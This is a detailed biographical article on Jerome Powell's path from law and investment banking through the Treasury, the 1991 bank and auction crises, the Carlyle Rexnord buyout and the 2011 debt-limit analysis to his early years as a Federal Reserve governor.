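# Jerome Powell's career from law and investment banking to Federal Reserve chair

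## Law, investment banking and the Treasury, 1975 to 1993

Jerome H. Powell (born 1953) is an American lawyer and former investment banker who chaired the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, from February 5, 2018 to May 22, 2026. He joined its Board of Governors in 2012 and remains a governor, with a term that runs to January 31, 2028 (Federal Reserve History, *Jerome H. Powell*). He was the first chair since 1981 without a graduate degree in economics (Glaun, 2021, *5 Things You May Not Know About Jerome Powell*). He came to economics through law, deal-making and a little over two years at the Treasury Department.

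| Years | Post |
| --- | --- |
| 1975–1976 | Aide to Senator Richard Schweiker |
| 1979–1984 | Law clerk, then lawyer in New York |
| 1984–1990 | Investment banker at Dillon, Read & Co. |
| 1990–1992 | Assistant secretary of the Treasury |
| 1992–1993 | Under secretary of the Treasury |
| 1993 to about 2010 | Banking and private equity |
| 2010–2012 | Visiting scholar, Bipartisan Policy Center |
| 2012–2018 | Governor of the Federal Reserve |
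| 2018–2026 | Chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Since May 2026 | Governor only |

### The Federal Reserve and Treasury borrowing

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets short-term interest rates and supervises banks. Its governing body is a seven-member Board of Governors in Washington. The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them, for terms of up to 14 years. One governor leads the Board as chair for a renewable four-year term. That term is separate from the chair's term as governor, so a chair can step down from that role and stay on the Board, as Powell did. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a group of governors and regional bank presidents, votes on interest rates and bond purchases, and the chair has one vote.

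The Treasury borrows for the federal government by auctioning bills, notes and bonds, together called Treasury securities. In 1990 it sold more than $1.5 trillion of them, according to testimony by Powell that the Treasury released in September 1991. A large bidder names the yield (roughly, the interest rate) it will accept. The Treasury takes the lowest yields first and works upward until it has sold the whole offering. In 1991 each winner paid the price that matched its own bid, while small investors could ask to pay the average price.

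The Fed collects and checks the bids as the Treasury's agent. It also trades Treasury securities on its own account to carry out monetary policy. The firms it trades with are called primary dealers, and there were 39 of them in 1991.

### Law and Dillon Read

Powell earned a politics degree from Princeton in 1975 and spent about a year as a legislative assistant to Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican. He then attended Georgetown's law school, where he edited the law journal as editor-in-chief, and graduated in 1979. According to the official biography in the Senate Finance Committee's *Nominations of Jerome H. Powell and John Cunningham Dugan* (1992), he next clerked in New York for Judge Ellsworth Van Graafeiland of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. He practiced at Davis Polk & Wardwell from 1981 to 1983, then spent about a year at Werbel & McMillen, another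 New York firm.

That makes roughly three years as a practicing lawyer. In 1984 he moved to the investment bank Dillon Read, where he rose to senior vice president. He worked on mergers and acquisitions, on raising money for companies, and on merchant banking, in which a bank invests in businesses itself. None of this was government bond trading. Powell has since said that he first dealt seriously with Treasury markets as a Treasury official, so he learned that part of the job in office, and quickly. (He went back to Dillon Read for a time in 1995.)

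Nicholas Brady, a former chairman of Dillon Read, was Treasury secretary when Powell arrived. Powell had also worked at Dillon Read, and the connection probably helped him get the job, though the evidence is only circumstantial. He took the oath as assistant secretary for domestic finance on October 9, 1990. His office handled policy on banks and savings institutions, the management of the federal debt, and the rules for the government securities market. Robert Glauber, the under secretary for finance, ranked between him and Brady.

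### The Bank of New England, January 1991

The Bank of New England Corporation, a Boston company, grew very fast after a merger in 1985. The FDIC's *Banking Problems in the Northeast* reports that the company made more than a dozen acquisitions, lent heavily on real estate, and had $32 billion of assets in mid-1989. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures bank deposits and takes charge of failed banks.) The regional property market then declined, and by the end of 1990 a fifth of the company's loans were nonperforming. On Friday, January 4, 1991, the company announced that it expected a quarterly loss of $450 million, enough to make it insolvent, and depositors withdrew $1 billion.

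People in New England were already nervous because on January 1 the governor of Rhode Island had shut banks and credit unions that no longer had deposit insurance. The New Bagehot Project's *Rhode Island Limited Bank Holiday, 1991* documents the closures, which affected 45 institutions and froze about 300,000 accounts.

Federal insurance covered $100,000 per account. About $2 billion of the Bank of New England's deposits exceeded that limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Over 'Too Big to Fail' Theory Renewed* (1991). Officials could enforce the limit and leave holders of the uninsured money to wait for whatever the failed bank's assets eventually sold for, or they could cover all deposits in full.

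Powell (2013) described the decision in *Ending "Too Big to Fail"*, a speech to international bankers. He and his Treasury colleagues met FDIC and Fed officials that Sunday morning. They concluded that unless the FDIC protected every depositor, a run would probably hit all the money center banks (very large banks that rely on big, mostly uninsured deposits) on Monday. The country had not seen such a run since 1933. They decided "without dissent" to protect all depositors.

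The same day, the federal regulator of national banks declared the company's three main banks insolvent. The FDIC moved all their deposits into three temporary banks, which opened as usual on Monday. Only the Boston bank had failed because of its own losses. The Connecticut bank had lent it $1.5 billion and could not get the money back. The Maine bank failed because the FDIC used a new legal power to charge it for the expected losses in Boston, and it could not pay. The way the failure spread within one company helps explain why officials worried about banks outside it.

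FDIC chairman L. William Seidman gave the Senate a more local explanation at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *New England Bank Stabilized, Seidman Says*, he called the decision a judgment that nobody could prove right or wrong. The FDIC had wanted to stop the runs and keep the banks attractive to a buyer, and it cited severe financial conditions in the region. It also took over all the bank's currency and interest-rate contracts, although the law allowed it to pick only the ones worth keeping. Seidman said it did this because the Fed feared that American banks would otherwise lose standing in foreign exchange markets.

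Powell's account of an imminent national run goes further than this, and he gave it 22 years later. It could still be accurate, since a regulator who believed in January 1991 that the country's largest banks had been a day away from a run had good reason not to say so in public that month.

Powell's speech is also the main evidence that he was present for the discussions. He had been in his job for just under three months, and the FDIC's board had the formal authority to decide. By "we chose", Powell probably meant that three agencies agreed, and he was one of several Treasury people present.

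The rescue revived an argument about banks that are "too big to fail". Powell puts a bank in that class if people expect the government to do whatever is needed to save it, not just because it is large. The expectation matters because it lets the bank borrow more cheaply than its risks justify. People often date the practice of saving such banks to the 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank.

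The FDIC's protection of large depositors at the Bank of New England in 1991 was plainly unfair to those at smaller banks. Time's *Requium for a Heavyweight* reported that the FDIC had let large depositors take losses at Freedom National, a small Black-owned bank in Harlem that failed two months earlier. Members of the House Banking Committee complained on January 9 that full protection also removed big-bank customers' reason to care how a bank was run.

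The failure cost the FDIC about $733 million. The company held about $17 billion in deposits, so if the owners of the $2 billion above the insurance limit had shared that loss in proportion, they would have lost a little under $90 million. This rough estimate assumes that enforcing the limit would not have increased the losses, which the officials in the room doubted. But it suggests that the uninsured depositors had fairly little at stake, and that the main drawback of the rescue was its effect on what large depositors at other banks would now expect.

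Congress responded later in 1991 with a law that made it harder to protect uninsured deposits. Powell was unhappy that it left out the main proposals in the Treasury's plan to modernize banking law, such as letting banks branch across state lines. The Treasury had spent much of that year on the plan, which was based on a study directed by Powell's deputy John Dugan. Powell told the Senate Finance Committee that the law was an inadequate response to the industry's problems.

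### Salomon Brothers, August 1991

The second crisis of 1991 was in Powell's own area of responsibility. Traders at Salomon Brothers, a New York investment bank and the largest dealer in US government securities, had been cheating at the Treasury's auctions.

No bidder could win more than 35 percent of the securities offered to the public. The Treasury had first imposed a cap in 1962, at 25 percent, to keep a few buyers from ending up with most of an issue. Concentration matters because dealers sell new notes before the auction and deliver them afterward. If one firm buys nearly the whole issue, the other dealers must get the notes they owe from that firm, which can charge them high prices, a situation traders call a squeeze. Dealers who have been squeezed may stay away from later auctions, and the government then pays more to borrow. Powell estimated that an extra hundredth of a percentage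 point in interest on the government's marketable debt would cost about $230 million a year.

In July 1990 the Treasury had closed one loophole by announcing that it would ignore any amount above 35 percent of the offering that one bidder sought at a single yield. Bidders at the highest accepted yield split whatever remained in proportion to the size of their bids, which encouraged them to ask for absurd amounts. Without the limit, if $1 billion remained, a dealer who bid for $9 billion against $1 billion from everyone else would receive $900 million.

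A bigger gap remained because primary dealers could also bid for customers, each customer had its own 35 percent limit, and nobody routinely asked the customers whether the bids were real. Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, submitted bids in customers' names without their authorization. Salomon then took the notes, as it admitted in a statement quoted in the American Banker's *Salomon Says It Broke Treasury Bidding Rules, Suspends Two Managers*.

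An auction of five-year notes on February 21, 1991, nearly exposed the scheme. Powell described the episode in his September testimony, which the U.S. Treasury published. Salomon entered a bid for "Warburg Asset Management". The dealer S.G. Warburg had entered its own bid at the same yield, and the two bids together exceeded the 35 percent limit. When the New York Fed called, Salomon said it had made a mistake and meant Mercury Asset Management, a related British company. The Treasury accepted both bids and then looked into whether Mercury and Warburg counted as one bidder. It decided that they did and explained this in an April 17 letter to Mercury, with a copy to Mozer.

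Mozer had invented Mercury's $3.15 billion bid, but the question of whether Mercury had bid at all does not seem to have come up. Mercury and Warburg both answered the Treasury's letter without mentioning that Mercury had not bid. Still, the letter appears to have frightened Mozer into telling his superiors in late April, and they kept quiet for more than three months.

In the meantime, at the May auction of two-year notes, Salomon and a handful of customers took $10.6 billion of the $11.3 billion open to competitive bidders, or 94 percent, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The Treasury responded better this time. Dealers complained, the price of the notes was clearly abnormal, and before the end of May officials referred the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. John Gutfreund, Salomon's chairman, visited the Treasury on June 10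 to defend the firm but did not mention its false bid in February. He finally telephoned Glauber about it on August 9, the day Salomon made its first public admission.

On the morning of Sunday, August 18, after consulting the Fed and the SEC, the Treasury barred Salomon from its auctions. Salomon depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, so a public loss of confidence could have put it out of business within days. Warren Buffett, a large shareholder who was taking over as interim chairman that day, urgently phoned Brady, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Punishes Salomon, Rescinds Harsh Penalty*. Three senior officials resigned, the board fired two managing directors, and Buffett promised Brady proper controls. Within hours Brady softened the penalty, allowing Salomon to bid for itself but not for customers.

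Powell (2017), in *Treasury Markets and the TMPG*, said that the Treasury first barred Salomon from dealing on behalf of customers and then reduced that sanction. But in his 1991 testimony, three weeks after the events, he said that the Treasury first imposed a total ban and then reduced it to a ban on dealing for customers. News reports from the weekend of the events agree with the testimony.

Powell was an assistant secretary when he worked on Salomon, though the 2017 speech and Glaun both describe him as under secretary at the time. The U.S. Treasury's *Chronology of Events Involving Salomon Brothers* (October 1991) lists Glauber as under secretary and Powell as assistant secretary. April 7, 1992, a date often given for Powell's promotion, also looks too early, because at his Senate hearing on May 14, 1992, he still referred to assistant secretary as "the job I currently hold".

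The correction matters for judging Powell's role. Glauber took Gutfreund's call, and Brady took Buffett's and decided to relent. stories.finance's *The Salomon Brothers Treasury Auction Scandal*, written thirty years later, also credits Brady with the reprieve. The New York Fed decided which firms could be primary dealers. The SEC and the Justice Department had the power to pursue fraud, and the Treasury lent them its expertise. The Justice Department later settled claims over the false bids, along with an antitrust complaint about trading in the two-year notes, and Salomon paid $290 million in all.

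Powell ran the office responsible for the market and became the department's regular witness on it. He had submitted the *Statement of Jerome H. Powell before the Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance* (1991) to the House by September 4, and he made further appearances through the winter. He was clearly close to the decisions of that August weekend, but it is harder to tell how much his advice influenced them.

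In his 2013 speech, Powell said that Salomon had come within hours of failing. He cited *The Snowball*, Alice Schroeder's biography of Buffett, so his judgment rests at least partly on a book about the man who was pleading for the firm. Powell also said he recalled no talk of a government rescue. Because Salomon was a securities firm with no insured deposits, officials could not use the tool they had used in January. They eased a penalty that they had imposed themselves, and that was enough. Powell later saw the episode as a forewarning of the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which did enormous damage.

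### The joint report and the last year at the Treasury

In September 1991 Powell asked Congress to hold off on new laws for 90 days while the agencies reviewed the market. The review took about six weeks longer than that. The U.S. Treasury, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992) appeared on January 22, signed by Brady, SEC chairman Richard Breeden and Fed chairman Alan Greenspan. Powell, who has said he helped write it, defended the changes the next day in the *Statement By Powell Before The Senate Subcommittee On Securities* (1992).

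Some of the reforms targeted Mozer's method. Customers who won more than $500 million would have to confirm that the bid was theirs, and the Fed had already begun spot checks. Others weakened the privileges of the primary dealers by letting any registered broker or dealer bid for customers. The Treasury also promised to sell more of any security that became seriously scarce, whatever the cause. This was probably the most important change, because a trader who has cornered a security loses the advantage once the government can sell more of it.

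The agencies disagreed about how much more regulation to add. The Treasury, the SEC and the New York Fed wanted a standby power to make investors report very large holdings. The Fed's Board opposed it because it thought extra sales made the power unnecessary and officials would find it hard to resist using it. The SEC also wanted authority to require detailed records of trades, but the Treasury and the Fed thought the costs would outweigh the benefits. Powell returned to these questions as a Fed governor, and in 2017 he still favored the lighter approach. He argued that the market had mostly worked well and that more invasive rules might have harmed it.

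A proposal to charge every winning bidder the same price remained open. Under the existing system, winners paid what they had bid and risked overpaying, which favored dealers with good information about what others would bid. With a single price, the Treasury would give up some money on the highest bids, but bidders might offer more if they no longer feared overpaying. It was unclear which effect would be larger.

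Powell testified that two Treasury economists had studied single-price auctions in 1976 and found some evidence that they were slightly cheaper for the government. Their superiors blocked publication until 1980. The economists, who had left the department by then, found discrepancies in their data in 1981 and dropped the project. Fifteen years after the study, the Treasury still had no reliable answer about the cost of single-price auctions, and the joint report committed it only to consider them once it had computerized the bidding.

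By the spring of 1992 President Bush had nominated Powell to succeed Glauber as under secretary, the administration's chief voice on financial matters. Most of the questions at his hearing concerned the federal debt, then approaching $4 trillion. Powell called the deficit probably the biggest problem the country faced. He said he had slowly come to believe that the Constitution should require a balanced budget, and he wanted a cap on benefit programs whose spending rises automatically. Lloyd Bentsen, the committee's chairman, objected that a cap would only shift the problem elsewhere, because health care costs were driving the growth. Powell agreed that health care costs were the cause and said he was no expert on containing them.

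Bentsen also asked when the government would reach its debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, then $4.145 trillion. Powell said it would be December, or possibly January. Bentsen was wary because the Treasury had found a way to carry on past the last deadline the administration had named, and he asked whether Powell was holding anything back. Powell said he was not. He left the department on January 20, 1993, when the Bush administration ended.

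## Private equity and the 2011 debt-limit dispute, 1993 to 2012

After leaving the Treasury, Powell worked in finance for about 17 years. He started at Bankers Trust, a New York bank, where he ran mergers and acquisitions and "client coverage" (relations with corporate clients), according to the *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2003) of Rexnord, a company whose board he later joined. Some of the bank's largest corporate clients lost heavily on complicated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate), and the losses badly hurt the bank's reputation. His job titles don't suggest that he designed or sold these contracts, but as head of client coverage he presumably heard from clients who had lost money on them. Powell left in 1995 and spent the next two years as head of mergers and acquisitions at Dillon Read, his old firm.

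### Carlyle and the leveraged buyout

In 1997 Powell became a partner at the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm in Washington. Private equity firms raise money from pension funds and wealthy investors, use it to buy whole companies, and try to sell them at a profit. Carlyle typically sells after about five years. The partners choose the companies, negotiate the price, arrange the loans and sit on the boards. Powell founded and led the group that handled industrial companies within Carlyle's US buyout fund, according to Private Equity International's *Former Carlyle exec named to Federal Reserve*.

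Most of these purchases are leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer pays largely with borrowed money that the purchased company must repay. If the company fails, the fund loses its investment but does not owe the lenders the unpaid debt.

Powell's best-known deal was Rexnord, a Milwaukee maker of bearings, conveyor chain and other machine parts that belonged to the British company Invensys. When The Carlyle Group announced the $913 million purchase in September 2002, Powell praised Rexnord's "excellent free cash flow dynamics". Because its parts wear out, replacements made up about 60 percent of its North American sales, and a company with such steady income can carry a lot of debt.

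The purchase closed on November 25, 2002. Rexnord reported an initial price of $901.7 million, including $45 million for the seller's promise not to compete. The buyers raised about $945 million: a $360 million bank loan, $225 million of notes paying just over 10 percent interest, and $359.5 million from the new shareholders. The extra $43 million or so probably went mostly to fees and expenses, including $10 million for Carlyle, which also charged $2 million a year for advice. Carlyle's funds held 96 percent of the shares, and Rexnord's chairman and managers held the rest. Powell took one of Carlyle's three board seats and owned no shares in his own name.

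With $585 million of new debt, any change in Rexnord's value had a much larger effect on the shareholders' $360 million. The table leaves out interest and repayments:

| Change in Rexnord's value | Value of the company | Left after the debt | Shareholders' gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up 20% | $1,133 million | $548 million | +53% |
| None | $945 million | $360 million | 0 |
| Down 20% | $756 million | $171 million | −53% |
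| Down 38% | $585 million | Nothing | −100% |

In 2005 Rexnord bought Falk, another Milwaukee manufacturer, for $295 million. GlobalCapital's *Carlyle's Rexnord Powers Up For Falk Acquisition* reported that Rexnord borrowed $312 million for the purchase, so Carlyle's investors did not have to put in more money. In May 2006 Carlyle agreed to sell Rexnord, including Falk, to another private equity firm, Apollo, for $1.825 billion, and the sale closed on July 21.

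The journalist Christopher Leonard (2021), in *Jerome Powell's Fed policies have boosted the system that made him rich*, writes that Apollo paid over $900 million more for Rexnord than Carlyle had. Part of that difference reflects Falk, which Rexnord had bought on credit, so it was not all profit. By Leonard's figures, Rexnord owed about $753 million before the sale. Subtracting that debt from Apollo's price leaves about $1.07 billion for shareholders who had invested $360 million, a gain of roughly $710 million. If they took no dividends before the sale, they almost tripled their money in under four years.

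Without borrowing, the shareholders would have had to invest about $1.26 billion in Rexnord and Falk together. Even if they had kept the money that went to lenders as interest, they would have gained at most about 70 percent, instead of almost 200 percent.

It is less clear how much Carlyle improved the business, because most of the profit seems to have come from buyers' willingness to pay more for each dollar of earnings. In 2002 Carlyle paid about 7 times Rexnord's yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Apollo paid 11.6 times yearly earnings, according to the trade report *Rexnord is sold again, for $1.8bn*. At the 2002 multiple, Rexnord would have sold for only about $1.1 billion in 2006, and the shareholders would have got back roughly what they had put in. The comparison is rough because the two earnings figures may be defined differently. Easy credit probably helped.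 GlobalCapital's *Rexnord Inactive After Break* reported that Apollo's financing included a $610 million loan without the usual protections for lenders.

Powell's own share is not public. A person familiar with Carlyle told Leonard that outside investors received 80 percent of profits, and that the team behind a deal received 55 percent of the remaining 20 percent. On a $710 million gain, the team's share would be about $78 million. Leonard writes that Powell left Carlyle after the sale, but Federal Reserve History dates his partnership from 1997 through 2005, so he had probably left before Apollo bought the company. Partners who leave often keep a stake in their earlier deals, and Powell may well have done so. His 2018 disclosure forms put his wealth between $20 million and $55 million.

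### Criticism of the Rexnord deal

Leonard argues that the buyout began a period of "crushing debt, layoffs, pay cuts and offshoring". In early 2003, Milwaukee workers accepted an average pay cut of $3 an hour to stop Rexnord from moving 70 jobs to North Carolina. The company's annual interest rose from $24 million in 2002 to $45 million in 2004, and it exceeded profit in every full year under Carlyle.

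Rexnord's accounts make some of this look less serious. Interest had been about $37 million in both 2000 and 2001, so the 2002 figure was an unusually low one to compare with. Profit is what remains after interest, so a company can pay more interest than it earns in profit without being in trouble. Rexnord's 2002 earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, about $128 million after adjustments, would have covered the 2004 interest bill almost three times. The company was also closing plants and cutting staff before Carlyle bought it, and spent $56 million on restructuring in its last full year under Invensys.

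Still, the workers gave up pay within months of a deal that tightened their employer's finances, and probably few of them shared in the gain. Rexnord's debt was heaviest later, under Apollo, when it rose to about $2 billion, with interest of $105 million a year. In 2016 the company announced that it would close an Indianapolis plant and move the work to Mexico, eliminating 350 American jobs. Carlyle had sold its stake ten years earlier, so it is hard to blame Powell for that decision, although he had helped show that Rexnord could support this kind of financing.

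Powell did not answer Leonard's detailed questions about his private equity career. Tom Jansen, Rexnord's former chief financial officer, told Leonard that Carlyle's team had offered to help the company grow. He said they wanted any cuts made respectfully and were anxious to avoid bad publicity.

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Powell, attacks Carlyle's labor record more broadly. It cites, for example, Vought Aircraft, where Carlyle dismissed a fifth of the unionized workers a year after buying the company. Powell was a partner at the time, but that does not show he had a say in Vought. The group also complains about a 2009 strike at Vought, which took place four years after Powell left Carlyle.

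After Carlyle, Powell founded Severn Capital Partners, a small private equity firm that invested in specialty finance and industrial companies. In 2008 he became a managing partner of the Global Environment Fund, which invests in sustainable energy.

### The debt limit and the August 2011 forecast

By 2011 Powell was a visiting scholar at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank founded by two Democratic and two Republican former Senate majority leaders. He worked there for $1 a year, according to *How Jerome Powell stopped a US default -- in 2011*, a 2019 CNN story carried by WRAL. That summer he worked on the debt-limit dispute, in which the central question was when the government would run out of money. He had answered the same question as a Treasury official.

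Congress sets taxes and spending in one group of laws and caps federal borrowing in another. When spending exceeds revenue, the Treasury borrows the difference, until it reaches the debt limit. The limit does not cancel spending that Congress has already ordered. The Treasury can use accounting measures to keep paying its bills for a while, but after that it has only its cash and each day's revenue.

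The debt limit in 2011 was $14.3 trillion, and the Treasury reached it in May. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner estimated that the government would run out of money on August 2. Republicans had just won the House, many of them on promises to cut spending, and some thought the administration had more time than it said. Senator Bentsen had suspected much the same of Powell in 1992. The Treasury kept its model private, so members of Congress could not check the date.

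Powell first proposed explaining the debt limit to members. He soon saw that this would not persuade people who distrusted the Treasury's numbers, so he and his colleagues built their own model from public data. They used the Treasury's daily statements and data from earlier years to estimate what would come in and go out on each day of August, then looked for the "X Date", after which the Treasury could no longer pay every bill.

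Powell presented a first version of the analysis in June. Bloomberg's *800,000 jobs seen at risk in U.S. debt cap debate* (2011) reported his estimate that the government would be unable to fund about half its obligations from some point in early August. The July version, *Debt Limit Analysis* by Powell, Akabas, Adler and colleagues (2011), gave the same August 2 deadline as the Treasury. It projected $172.4 billion of revenue and $306.7 billion of bills due for August 3 to 31, so the Treasury would have to leave $134.3 billion, or 44 percent of the bills, unpaid.

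To show what that meant, they worked out two ways of spending the available money. Both paid for interest, Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and unemployment benefits, which together cost $141 billion. That left a little over $30 billion for everything else:

| Bills due August 3–31 | If the Treasury protected the biggest programs | If it protected the safety net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense contractors, $31.7 billion | Paid | Unpaid |
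| Food aid, welfare, housing and veterans' programs, $18.9 billion | Unpaid | Paid |
| College tuition aid and special education, $14.0 billion | Unpaid | Paid |
| Federal salaries and benefits, $14.2 billion | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Active-duty military pay, $2.9 billion | Unpaid | Unpaid |

The monthly totals understated the problem, because money would not arrive when bills fell due. On August 3 the Treasury expected $12 billion in revenue and owed $32 billion, including $23 billion for Social Security. Even if it paid nobody else, it would have needed until August 5 to collect enough for those checks. On August 15 it expected $22 billion and owed $29 billion in interest. To pay bondholders on time, it would have had to save cash over the preceding days by delaying other payments.

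The Treasury also had about $470 billion of debt maturing in August. It could replace this debt without breaching the limit, since selling new securities to repay old ones leaves the total unchanged, but it would have to find buyers in the middle of a crisis. Powell and his coauthors expected it to pay higher interest rates, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that an auction would attract too few bids.

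A PBS commentary disputed how serious the danger was, predicting that the Treasury would avoid an official default by continuing to pay interest, which would cost about $30 billion in August against some $200 billion of revenue. Powell's team also assumed that the Treasury would try to choose which bills to pay, but they expected chaos because it would have to choose among 80 million payments a month. The daily figures are a stronger objection to the PBS prediction than the number of payments, because they show that enough revenue for the month would not guarantee enough cash on the 15th.

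### Whether the analysis changed votes

Powell presented the figures to members of Congress in more than 50 slides. He told them that the Treasury had no "secret bag of tricks" to keep paying after August 2, and that on some days it would have to delay all payments, including Social Security. The Bipartisan Policy Center also supplied data for interactive tools from Bloomberg, PBS and the Washington Post that let the public try to balance the government's books.

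Two days before the deadline, Republican leaders agreed to raise the limit in return for large future spending cuts. A former aide to the House leadership told CNN that Powell had convinced almost all the members who believed in prioritizing payments that it was folly. The aide was apparently in the room, but was anonymous and was speaking eight years later, when Powell was chair of the Fed. Most of the other praise in WRAL comes from Powell's former colleagues at the center, none of whom names a member who changed a vote because of him.

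Congress had many other reasons to settle. A July commentary from the Tax Policy Center, another Washington research group, said Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had dropped his demand for immediate cuts mostly because he feared a default would ruin the party's reputation. It also cited the economic damage and pointed to Powell's daily figures. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and the credit rating agencies were warning Congress too, and Republicans did get spending cuts. Powell himself had expected Congress to act, as he wrote in *Why Congress Will Pass the Debt Limit Increase*, a post from earlier in the dispute.

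Powell probably did change what many members of Congress believed about the deadline, because an outside estimate by a Republican who had done the job at the Treasury was hard to dismiss as an Obama administration tactic. The headline's claim that he "stopped a US default" goes well beyond the evidence. The delay in reaching a settlement still added $1.3 billion to federal borrowing costs in 2011, according to an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

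### Simulating the failure of a large financial firm

In October 2011, just before his nomination to the Fed's Board, Powell helped design a public simulation of a giant financial firm's failure. Former senior officials and private-sector experts played the parts, and the FDIC, the Fed and the industry helped prepare it. The exercise tested the FDIC's new power under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to take over a failing financial firm if an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the whole financial system.

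In his 2013 speech on banks that are too big to fail, Powell said the crises of 1991 had initially made him doubt that officials could safely close one of the largest firms. Such a firm consists of many legal entities in many countries. If each went through its own insolvency, creditors would be unsure of their claims and might pull their money out of that firm and then out of others.

An FDIC plan called "single point of entry" changed his mind. A large financial group usually has a parent company at the top that owns the banks and other businesses below it. The plan puts only the parent through the failure process. As Powell described it, the steps are:

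1. The FDIC takes control of the parent company and leaves the businesses below it open.
2. It moves the parent's assets, mainly its ownership of those businesses, into a new "bridge" company.
3. It wipes out the parent's shareholders. If their money does not cover the losses, it reduces what the parent owes to its unsecured bondholders.
4. It gives the bondholders shares or new debt in the bridge company in exchange for what they are still owed, which returns the firm to private owners.
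5. If the bridge company runs short of cash in the meantime, the FDIC lends to it. The FDIC must recover any cost from the firm's assets or from a charge on the financial industry.

Suppose a parent company has raised $60 billion from shareholders and $100 billion from bondholders and put it all into its businesses, which then lose $70 billion. The shareholders lose everything, the bondholders lose $10 billion, and depositors at the group's banks lose nothing. The bondholders' remaining $90 billion becomes their stake in the bridge company. If they take all of it as shares, the new parent starts with no bonds to repay.

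The new method puts losses on long-term bondholders, who have to wait for their bonds to mature and cannot withdraw their money at once, the way officials feared depositors would in the Bank of New England crisis. Powell called it "a classic simplifier", since officials would have to handle one failed company instead of hundreds.

Powell was careful to say that the plan made it "theoretically possible" for a banking group to fail without a rescue. The parent must have enough long-term debt to absorb the losses, and in 2013 regulators were still considering whether to require a minimum. Foreign authorities might also seize the local branches and subsidiaries to protect their own depositors, which would break up the group that the plan is meant to keep together. Officials could use a simulation to check whether the steps fitted together, but not whether real creditors would stay, because the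 participants had none of their own money at stake.

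## Federal Reserve governor and nominee for chair, 2012 to 2018

On December 27, 2011, President Obama announced that he would nominate Powell and Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and a Democrat, to the two empty seats on the Board of Governors. The Board had been short of members for more than five years, according to CNNMoney's *Obama tries to fill Fed board* (2011). Senate Republicans had blocked Obama's previous choice, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Peter Diamond, who withdrew in June 2011. Fox News reported that the Republicans called Diamond unqualified and too sympathetic to government intervention in the economy.

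No president had nominated a member of the other party to the Board since 1988. Obama probably paired Powell, a Republican, with Stein, a Democrat, to win votes from both parties. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, said in an NPR story carried by KASU (2011) that he believed the pairing was deliberate. He also thought the two men complemented each other, since Stein was an academic and Powell had run businesses and worked in government. Powell's help in the debt-limit dispute may also have counted in his favor, though nobody in the administration seems to have said so.

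Despite the pairing, Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, held up both nominees because he expected them to support what he saw as Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's dangerously easy monetary policy. American Banker reported a second reason. Some new bank regulations needed five votes on the Board, so any one of the five governors then in office could block a rule. With seven governors, a rule could pass even if two objected.

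JPMorgan Chase then disclosed a $2 billion trading loss, and Democrats used the news to press for a vote. On May 17, 2012, the Senate confirmed Powell by 74 to 21 and Stein by 70 to 24. Powell took office on May 25 to serve the rest of a term that ended on January 31, 2014. Obama renominated him that month, and the Senate confirmed him for a full term on June 12, 2014, by 67 to 24.

### How the bond purchases were meant to work

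By 2012 the Fed had held short-term interest rates near zero for more than three years, and unemployment was still about 8 percent. The Fed could not cut short-term rates much further, so it tried to lower long-term rates by buying bonds on a very large scale, a policy called quantitative easing. It had already completed two rounds of these purchases.

A bond's payments are fixed, so a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower return. A ten-year bond that costs $1,000 and pays $30 a year yields 3 percent. If heavy buying pushes its price up to $1,044, a new buyer earns only 2.5 percent. Investors who sell to the Fed then buy other bonds and shares, which makes borrowing cheaper for companies too. The third round began with mortgage-backed securities, which pass homeowners' loan payments on to investors, so the most direct effect would be cheaper mortgages.

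On September 13, 2012, the FOMC agreed to buy $40 billion of these securities a month. In December it added $45 billion a month of Treasury securities. It set no total and said it would continue until the outlook for jobs improved substantially. Beckner reported that, according to the minutes of the September meeting, most participants liked this flexibility to adjust the purchases if the economy changed or the costs turned out to be high.

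Powell worried that the Fed could lose money on the bonds it was buying, and that investors might react badly when it stopped buying, as it eventually had to. The Fed pays for bonds by creating deposits for banks, and it pays interest on those deposits. If short-term rates later rise above what the bonds earn, the Fed loses money.

### What Powell said behind closed doors

Powell said little about the program in public. The Fed publishes transcripts of FOMC meetings after about five years, and those from 2012 show that he supported it reluctantly. Timiraos reported in *Powell Backed Fed's Bond-Buying Plan With Reservations in 2012* that Powell said in August the case for a third round was not yet strong enough. He was coming to think that the Fed could manage the risk of inflation and the difficulty of exiting the program, but he raised the possibility of losses on its holdings.

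In September he voted for the purchases "with a certain lack of enthusiasm". He said earlier rounds had responded to a financial crisis, while this one was "a straightforward jobs program", and he saw no threat of recession or deflation (a general fall in prices) that would justify using every tool. He expected only small benefits, and worried that the Fed was "piling up risks for the future" and might find the purchases hard to give up. The vote was 11 to 1, with only Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, against (Federal Reserve, 2012).

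Powell's main objection, in October, was about how the committee would ever decide that it had bought enough. The Fed then held about $2.8 trillion, and Wall Street dealers expected the total to reach $4 trillion by early 2014. Powell asked why it would stop there. Markets would usually cheer for more, and the Fed's models would always show that buying helped, while he would probably always think they overestimated the benefit. He also said his colleagues were "way too confident" that they could slow or reverse the purchases smoothly. (The holdings eventually reached $4.5 trillion.)

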